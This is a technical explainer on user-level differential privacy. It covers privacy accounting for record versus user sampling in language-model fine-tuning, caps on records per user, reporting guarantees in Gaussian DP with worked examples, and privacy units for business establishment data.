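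The gap is larger in the training run that Kato and colleagues simulated, where the power-of-two rule gave ε = 2,100 for 32 records. Treating the total loss of the binomial mixture as normally distributed gives about 300, which is a seventh of their figure but still too large to offer useful protection. It is more than 100 times the ε of 2.85 for one record, so the nearly linear growth that Ganesh found does not hold in general. Over many rounds, the average privacy loss grows roughly with k², and this average makes up most of ε once ε is large.

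### Sampling whole users

The training program can also sample users instead of records. For each sampled user, it averages the gradients of up to k records, clips the average to length C and adds it to the sum. The user then counts as a single record in the privacy accounting, so k does not affect the guarantee. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) compared the two designs in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. They used the exact analysis for both so that loose accounting would not put record sampling at a disadvantage.

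They hold the number of gradients per round fixed. If every user has k records, a batch of sampled users contains only 1/k as many users as a batch of sampled records contains records. Each user therefore has more weight in the average, and so does the noise. Record sampling adds less noise than user sampling when

σ_record · C_record < k · σ_user · C_user.

Charles and colleagues conjecture that, at the same sampling rate, record sampling never needs more than k times the noise multiplier of user sampling. They prove a version of this for Rényi divergence at integer orders, in one direction. With user sampling, either all of a user's records influence the round or none do, whereas with record sampling the number that enter usually stays closer to its average, which reveals less.

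Whether record sampling or user sampling adds less noise depends on how similar each user's gradients are. For example, with four records per user and a 1% sampling rate, record sampling needs a noise multiplier of 3.14 to match the divergence of user sampling with σ = 1 at order 2. If a user's four gradients are identical, both designs need the same C, and record sampling adds 22% less noise because 3.14 is less than 4, the number of records per user. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, their average is about half as long as each one. User sampling can then halve C, so the comparison becomes 3.14 against 2, and user sampling adds 36% less noise.

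### Experiments with language models

Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter language model, small by current standards, on two datasets. Stack Overflow has about 136 million examples from 342,477 users. CC-News has about 708,000 examples, which they grouped by web domain into 8,759 "users". On Stack Overflow, user sampling did at least as well as record sampling in every setting, and its advantage was largest when ε was small or the computing budget was large. On CC-News, user sampling did better in many settings, but not all.

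Their paper reports that a small ε favours user sampling on CC-News too. A later summary by Ganesh and Charles (2025), *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, instead reports that user sampling was not the better design on CC-News when more privacy was needed or the computing budget was small. Both accounts report that user sampling was usually better and that both designs improved on the model without fine-tuning.

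The experiments are better evidence about which design works best than about the privacy of any trained model. The programs shuffled the data for efficiency, but the privacy accounting assumed random sampling. Shuffling can give weaker privacy, so Charles and colleagues warn against reporting privacy figures calculated this way for sensitive data. For CC-News, the accounting also assumed ten times as many users as the dataset contained.

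*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with a 125-million-parameter model. The experiments used 240,173 Enron emails, with each sender as a user, and 9,600 records of book summaries, with each book as a user. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the emails, perplexity at ε = 1 was 33.50 with record sampling and 33.36 with user sampling. At ε = 8, the figures were 28.51 and 28.32. On the book summaries, the two designs differed by at most 0.12.

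These differences are small compared with the increase in perplexity from privacy itself, since training on the emails without noise gave a perplexity below 20. They may also be partly due to the implementation of record sampling, which repeated records for users who had too few to reach the cap. Chua and colleagues note that this may have made its results worse. Record sampling requires few changes to existing training software, while user sampling may require a new system for loading the data.

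### How many records to keep

A data holder who limits each user to k records must choose k, and Kato and colleagues describe a problem with both large and small values. If k is the largest number of records that any user has, one unusually active user determines how much noise is added for everybody. If k is smaller, the data holder must discard records, and the remaining data may no longer represent the original.

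*Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) studies averages over users with unequal numbers of records, and treats those numbers as public. Suppose the shop wants its average price per coffee. Ninety customers bought one coffee each for $3, ten customers bought ten each for $5, and no coffee can cost more than $5. The true average is $4.05. Keeping one record per customer gives $3.20, because it discards most of the expensive coffees. Keeping every record removes the bias, but changing one customer's prices can then shift the total by $50 instead of $5.

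| Records kept per customer | Bias | Typical error at μ = 1 | Typical error at μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.85 | $0.85 | $0.89 |
| 4 | −$0.44 | $0.46 | $0.88 |
| 10 | 0 | $0.26 | $1.32 |

The errors combine the bias with Gaussian noise. Keeping every record is best when privacy is weak, but when privacy is strong, the noise from ten records adds more error than the bias from discarding some. Chua and colleagues saw the same pattern with record sampling on the Enron emails, where they tried caps of two, five and ten records per sender. At ε = 1, five was best, with a perplexity of 34.26, compared with 35.67 for two and 35.23 for ten. At ε = 8, ten was best.

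Which records the data holder keeps also matters. In the same study, keeping each sender's ten longest emails gave slightly better results than keeping ten at random, but on the book summaries no selection rule was consistently best. Cohen-Addad and colleagues aim to keep as many records as possible, and their algorithm can give each user a different cap.

In DP-SGD, raising the cap on records per user sometimes barely increases the privacy loss. If every user has enough records to reach the new cap, the dataset grows, and a batch of the same size samples each record less often. At σ = 1, the Rényi divergence per round at order 2 is 0.0027 with a cap of one record and 4% sampling, and 0.0029 with a cap of four and 1% sampling. This explains the advice in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that a larger cap barely affects ε if the batch size and number of rounds stay the same. But if most users have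 only one record, raising the cap hardly enlarges the dataset, and the sampling rate stays near 4%. The divergence for a user with four records is then 0.057, about 20 times higher.

For record sampling, Charles and colleagues found that the median number of records per user was a good cap at all the privacy levels and computing budgets they tested. The median was about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on CC-News. *How to DP-fy Your Data* suggests the median as a starting point for further tuning. The median depends on the data, so the data holder should compute it with a private algorithm and account for the privacy loss.

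With user sampling, k affects the amount of computation but not the guarantee. Charles and colleagues found it better to add users to each batch before using more records per user. Earlier federated learning experiments on Stack Overflow used 1,000 users per round and 256 records per user. Using 4,096 users and 64 records per user gave a lower error for about the same amount of computation.

### Learning from users with similar data

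Averaging each user's records can greatly reduce the noise that private learning needs, if the records are similar across users. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows that when each user has m records, the error due to privacy falls in proportion to 1/√m for several learning tasks, including estimating averages in many dimensions. If all the records come from the same distribution, the users' averages lie within a distance proportional to 1/√m of each other. An algorithm can then limit each user's influence to that range and add correspondingly less noise.

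Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, apply this idea to learning how often each of d possible values occurs. They measure the error by the largest mistake γ in the probability of any set of values. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of users required under pure ε-differential privacy is

d/(γ²m) + d/(γ√m · ε) + d/ε.

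The first term is the ordinary sampling error, which exists even without privacy. The second is the error added by privacy, and it falls with √m. The third is a minimum error that more records per user cannot reduce.

Suppose d = 100, γ = 0.05, ε = 1 and each user has 100 records. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives 700 users. Plain group privacy would require ε = 0.01 for each record. The formula with m = 1 then gives 250,000 records, or 2,500 users. Under group privacy, the privacy requirement adds d/(γε) users to the number needed, however many records each user has.

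An earlier algorithm needed the same number of users but could take exponential time. Kamath and colleagues' algorithm runs in polynomial time. It scores a candidate answer by how many users' data it would have to discard before the rest looked like samples from a single distribution close to that answer. Replacing one user's data changes the score by at most 1, however many records that user has, so the algorithm can protect whole users without group privacy.

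The privacy guarantee holds for any data, but the accuracy depends on users having similar data. Kamath and colleagues allow small differences between users, which add to the error in proportion to their size. Large differences remove the advantage. Chua and colleagues tested whether one such method, by Asi and Liu, could help with language models. The method adds less noise than ordinary user sampling only if most users' gradients are within about a tenth of the clipping length of one another. In their data, the gradients were about the full clipping length apart.

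Computation is another obstacle. In *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Lowy, Liu and Asi (2024) describe earlier algorithms for this kind of training as impractical for many large problems. Among other restrictions, those algorithms required the number of users to grow polynomially with the number of model parameters.

### Separate limits for records and users

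When ε is the same for everyone, a user-level guarantee protects each of the user's records at least as well as it protects the user. That may not be enough if records and users have their own privacy budgets, or limits on ε. A bank might allow ε = 1 for a customer as a whole but only 0.1 for a large cash deposit. A mechanism that uses the customer's full budget could then exceed the deposit's limit.

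*Hybrid-PDP* enforces both limits. A simple solution would use the smallest record budget or, if lower, the smallest user budget divided by the largest possible number of records. But one extreme record or user could force the mechanism to add a great deal of noise. The paper's first alternative keeps each user's records in order of increasing budget, stopping before the total of their budgets would exceed the user's budget. For a user with a budget of 1 and records with budgets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, it keeps the first three.

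But adding a record with a budget of 0.2 now pushes out the record with a budget of 0.5, so two records differ between the kept sets. The privacy loss could then reach 0.7, far above the new record's budget. The final method therefore chooses a threshold privately, discards every record with a budget below it, and lowers the remaining budgets to the threshold before limiting each user. With a threshold of 0.3, the user in the example loses the record with a budget of 0.1 and keeps the other three, which together use 0.9.

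The data holder can then run an ordinary record-level mechanism on the remaining records. In tests on counts, sums and maximums, the error was on average 16.56 times lower (median 6.61) than with the best alternative in each setting. The method discards the records with the strictest limits first, so it works best when those records are rare or contribute little to the answer.

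## What a user-level guarantee says about attacks, and how to report it

In the running example, a user with four records in one part has μ = 0.8. This limits how well anyone can tell from the ten noisy counts whether the user is in the data. If an attacker accepts a false positive rate of p, the detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ).

At p = 10%, the detection rate is at most 14% for one record and about 32% for the user. Statisticians call p the significance level of the test and the detection rate its power. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) interprets the parameters of several privacy definitions in these terms and warns that readers often misinterpret δ.

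The detection rate also determines how much an attacker can trust a positive result. In the table, the attacker initially considers presence and absence equally likely.

| False positive rate | Detection rate, one record | Chance that a positive result is right | Detection rate, four records | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 66% | 1.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 63% | 6.3% | 86% |
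| 10% | 14.0% | 58% | 31.5% | 76% |

An attacker who rarely declares a user present can therefore be right most of the time, but will miss nearly everyone who is present. How often a positive result is right also depends on the share of candidates who are in the data. If only one in a hundred is, a positive result at a 1% false positive rate is right at most 6% of the time.

The same formula bounds an attacker's chance of guessing a user's data. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) takes p to be the attacker's chance of guessing correctly without seeing the output. If an attacker could guess a customer's four purchases with probability 10% beforehand, the release raises that to at most 31.5%.

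To see why, suppose the attacker names a particular value of the user's records with probability a when the user is absent. When the user is present and that value is true, the attacker names it with probability at most F(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + μ). Because F is concave, the average of F(a) over all possible values is at most F applied to the average of a. That average is at most p, because an output computed without the user adds nothing to what the attacker already knew.

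### Computing μ numerically

DP-SGD has no simple formula for μ, but numerical accountants can compute its trade-off function. They approximate the privacy loss by a distribution on a finite grid. Each threshold on that grid gives a false positive rate a_i and a false negative rate b_i, and straight lines join these points. Gomez and colleagues show that the smallest valid μ is

μ = max_i [Φ⁻¹(1 − a_i) − Φ⁻¹(b_i)].

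Each term is the distance between two bell curves that would give the same two error rates. Checking the corners is enough because G_μ is convex, so if it lies on or below every corner, it also lies on or below the lines between them.

Earlier formulas for the μ of DP-SGD were exact only in the limit of many rounds and could understate the privacy loss. The numerical μ is a valid bound for the actual number of rounds. To compute a user-level μ, the accountant must start from user-level distributions, such as Ganesh's binomial mixture. Adding and removing the user can give different values of δ but the same μ, because swapping a_i and b_i leaves the formula unchanged.

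To measure how much information is lost by reporting only μ, Gomez and colleagues use a quantity called regret. If f is the true trade-off function, the regret is the smallest κ ≥ 0 for which

f(a + κ) − κ ≤ G_μ(a) at every false positive rate a.

Regret is the most by which the reported guarantee can understate an attacker's lowest possible probability of guessing wrong about whether the user is present, whatever the attacker's initial belief. Gomez and colleagues treat μ as an essentially complete description when the regret is below 1%. At that level, the reported guarantee overstates the largest gap between the attack's detection rate and false positive rate by at most two percentage points.

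The paper's main example is an image classifier trained with DP-SGD for 2,000 rounds, with a noise multiplier of 9.4 and a sampling rate of 33%. For one record, μ = 1.57 (a table in the paper lists 1.3 for the same model, but only 1.57 matches the attack rates). The regret is 0.10% for μ and 21.7% for a single (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a 10% false positive rate, the full curve limits the detection rate to 61%, while the pair allows up to 99.95%.

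Gomez and colleagues also report a regret of 20.8% for the whole Rényi curve, but much of this comes from converting the curve with the sharper (ε, δ) formula described earlier. For plain Gaussian noise with μ = 1.57, Riess and colleagues' conversion would have a regret of about 7%.

The choice of what to report makes a similar difference for the user in the running example:

| Reported guarantee | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | At 10% false positives |
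|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.80, from the noise itself | 6.3% | 31.5% |
| μ = 1.00, from the record's ρ alone | 9.3% | 39.1% |
| ε = 3.39 at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 29.7% | 97.0% |

The (ε, δ) pair is exact at its own δ but gives little information about attacks with moderate error rates. Pairs are also hard to compare, since δ usually depends on the number of people in the data. In Gomez and colleagues' conversion table, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their μ values, 1.26 and 1.31, can be compared directly because a lower μ means more privacy.

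For DP-SGD, the regret stayed below 1% in tests with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 training rounds. Those tests were for single records. A user with several records can shift a batch further than one record can, so the data holder should recompute the regret from the user-level curve.

### Where μ fits less well

Laplace noise has a different trade-off function from Gaussian noise. When the noise scale equals the sensitivity, Gomez and colleagues find a regret of 3.70% for μ and 3.43% for pure ε. These figures apply to a user with four records in a part with Laplace noise of scale 4, because the user can shift the count by 4.

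For that user, direct calculation gives μ = 1.03. The fit is worst in relative terms at low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the Laplace noise limits the detection rate to 0.27%, but a reader who knows only μ must allow for up to 2.0%, so ε = 1 is more informative here. Randomised response fits even less well, with a regret of 5.8% in Gomez and colleagues' example.

Some mechanisms have no finite μ, and for others nobody has worked out a trade-off function. In either case, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of (ε, δ) pairs or the value of ρ, along with the usual ε at a fixed δ.

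### Choosing a value of μ

Most existing guidance on acceptable privacy loss is about ε. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, therefore ask which μ carries the same risk as a given pure ε. Under pure differential privacy, the detection rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate p. Under GDP, the largest possible ratio grows as p falls, so the answer depends on p. For p below 1/(e^ε + 1), the two guarantees allow the same ratio when

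μ = Φ⁻¹(e^ε · p) − Φ⁻¹(p).

At ε = 1, this gives μ = 0.40 for p = 1% and μ = 0.23 for p = 0.001%. Kulynych and Honkela also match the chance that a positive result is right at a fixed detection rate, which gives μ from 0.35 down to 0.22 over the same range of rates. Their third method matches ε at a fixed δ. Based on all three methods, they recommend μ = ε/5 as a conservative general rule, or μ = ε/3 where low-probability events can be ignored.

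If the shop's policy allowed ε = 1 per user, the conservative rule would set μ = 0.2. With four records in one part, the shop would need noise with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5. The looser rule would require 12.

The rule can help set a budget, but it can't replace a proof. A mechanism known only to satisfy pure differential privacy with ε = 1 is guaranteed to be 1.23-GDP, not the rule's 0.2-GDP. The rule is also not conservative when δ is very small. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁹, Gomez and colleagues' table gives μ = 0.35, which is below the rule's 0.4.

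### What a report must state

A reader can check a user-level claim only if the data holder explains how they reached it. Suppose the ten parts are months and the shop reports μ = 0.8. The table lists what else the shop should publish.

| Item | What the shop should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | All records of one customer over all ten months | A guarantee for one customer in one month would not cover the other months |
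| Neighbour relation | Add or remove one customer | If a customer's records could be replaced by four in another month, μ would be 1.13 |
| Cap and enforcement | At most k = 4 records per customer; the shop keeps four at random and discards the rest | A customer with eight records in one month would have μ = 1.6 |
| Partition rule | Records are divided by month, with no monthly cap, so a customer may be in several parts | The maximum rule does not apply to user-level bounds here |
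| Route of conversion | Gaussian noise with σ = 5; μ calculated directly as 4/5 | Someone who knew only ρ for one record could prove no better than μ = 1.00 |

If the shop also reports ε, it should state δ and the number of customers used to choose it.

Published guarantees have sometimes omitted these details or stated them unclearly. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which Damien Desfontaines maintains on the blog *Ted is writing things*, describes a Google release of urban mobility data with ε = 0.66. The original paper did not explicitly state the unit of privacy, so readers could have thought the guarantee covered a whole user. After other researchers pointed this out, the authors clarified that the guarantee covered whether a user made a trip between two particular areas in a particular week.

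Facebook's dataset on shared web links shows why a report should state the cap. Its formal guarantee protects a single action, such as viewing a post. For each type of action, Facebook chose the noise so that 99% of users had ε = 0.41 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for all their actions of that type. Unusually active users have a weaker guarantee, so ε = 0.41 is not a user-level guarantee for everyone.

*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) presents a prototype registry of 21 real deployments, meant to make such details easier to find. The 16 practitioners who tried it generally judged the privacy parameters together with the unit. One warned that a guarantee for a user's data on a single day eventually becomes meaningless if an attacker can watch the user over time. For example, a daily guarantee of μ = 0.8 weakens to μ = 0.8 × √30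 ≈ 4.4 over 30 days.

Two participants wanted the full curve of (ε, δ) pairs, because a single pair translates poorly into attack risk. Others wanted reasons for the design choices, links to evidence, and published code. The participants were mostly experts recruited through the researchers' professional networks, so the study is weaker evidence of what the public would need.

The prototype has three levels of detail. The middle level requires the unit and the privacy parameters, but only the most detailed level requires an exact definition of neighbouring datasets and an account of how the privacy losses combine, so a middle-level entry is not enough to check a user-level claim. Even a detailed entry that said only "parallel composition" could hide the mistake of applying the maximum rule to users who appear in several parts.

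Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) proposed that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology host a public registry of differential privacy deployments. Under the plan in Howarth's *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), editors would check whether entries are complete but wouldn't evaluate the quality of the deployment, so readers would still have to check the accounting themselves.

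### Missing identifiers and other people's records

The shop can enforce a cap only if it can tell which records belong to the same customer. OpenDP's *The Local Model* gives the example of a taxi passenger who opens a new account for every trip. A guarantee for each account then protects little more than a single trip. If a coffee customer's identifier changed every month, a cap of four records per identifier would allow 40 records over ten months. The customer's μ could reach 0.8 × √10 ≈ 2.5, which would allow a detection rate of up to 89% at a 10% false positive rate.

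A data holder without reliable identifiers can still state a guarantee for any k records and leave readers to judge how many records a person might have. The Wikimedia Foundation did something similar for its older page-view statistics. According to Desfontaines's list, the data from February 2017 to February 2023 have ε = 1 for 30 page views per day. Group privacy then gives ε = 3 for someone who viewed 90 pages in a day. For newer data, Wikimedia reports a guarantee for all of a user's views in a day.

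Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)*, note that many text datasets lack reliable user identifiers. They illustrate the risk with two yes-or-no secrets that differ 98% of the time, each reported correctly with probability 72%. One report can change the attacker's odds about the first secret by a factor of 2.6, within the limit of e¹ ≈ 2.7 for ε = 1, but both reports together can change them by a factor of 6.3.

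If the data holder knew that both secrets belonged to one person, group privacy would cover this attack, because two records allow a factor of 2.6² ≈ 6.6. Otherwise, the data holder can't tell how many records to count. Chen, Li and colleagues instead train attack models on the noisy data and add noise where the attacks succeed too often. In their text experiment, this reduced the measured leakage from about 0.33 to 0.12, but an attacker stronger than these models might learn more.

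The calculation is the same if the second secret comes from a friend's record. A user-level guarantee compares the output with and without the user's own records, so records about that user in other people's accounts stay in both datasets. Suppose a colleague's account contains two records of coffees bought for a customer who has four records of their own that month. Six records depend on the customer, so μ is 1.2 instead of 0.8, and the highest detection rate at 10% false positives rises from 31.5% to 47%.

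If each record lists everyone it concerns, the data holder can treat those people as its owners and limit each owner's contribution with a method like Cohen-Addad and colleagues'. But emails and photographs often have no such list.

### Establishments with thousands of employees

Business data may have no useful cap even when every record's owner can be identified. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers over 10 million establishments, or individual business locations. An establishment might be an ice-cream shop with three employees or Disneyland Resort, with about 36,000. To protect establishments, the Bureau currently withholds about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million statistics in its tables.

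Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, explain why neither the employee nor the establishment works as the unit of privacy. Noise that hides one employee would reveal Disneyland's workforce too precisely. Hiding the whole establishment would take so much noise that the regional statistics would be meaningless. At μ = 1, for example, the noise would have a standard deviation of 36,000 employees.

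Their proposal doesn't try to hide that an establishment exists, which is usually public anyway. It protects the establishment's exact size instead. Two possible employment counts x and y are neighbours if

|√x − √y| ≤ γ,

and the μ-GDP bound applies to every such pair. With γ = 0.5, the neighbours of 3 run from about 1.5 to 5, and those of 36,000 from about 35,810 to 36,190. A rule based on a fixed percentage would fit both businesses badly. Ten per cent hides almost nothing about the ice-cream shop but covers thousands of employees at Disneyland.

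Webb and colleagues chose the square root because an attacker could already estimate an establishment's workforce with an error roughly proportional to √x by surveying a random sample of local residents. The published statistics should not make it easy to get a much more accurate estimate.

Group privacy also applies here, with distance measured in steps of γ on the square-root scale instead of added records. If two counts are m steps apart, the guarantee is mμ. Going from 3 employees to none takes 4 steps, so the guarantee for the ice-cream shop's existence is 4μ. For Disneyland, going from 36,000 to none takes 380 steps, and a guarantee of 380μ gives no protection for any practical μ.

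Other proposals give larger businesses larger privacy parameters. The Census Bureau used this approach in demonstration tables for County Business Patterns, another set of business statistics. For a business with four employees and an annual payroll of $100,000, ε is 34.92 at δ = 10⁻⁵, as calculated in Desfontaines's list. Webb and colleagues argue that openly giving some businesses weaker guarantees is hard to justify as public policy. Their method gives every establishment the same μ, but a large business still gets less protection relative to its size, because its neighbouring values cover a smaller percentage range. A report on such a release must therefore state the square-root rule and γ along with μ.
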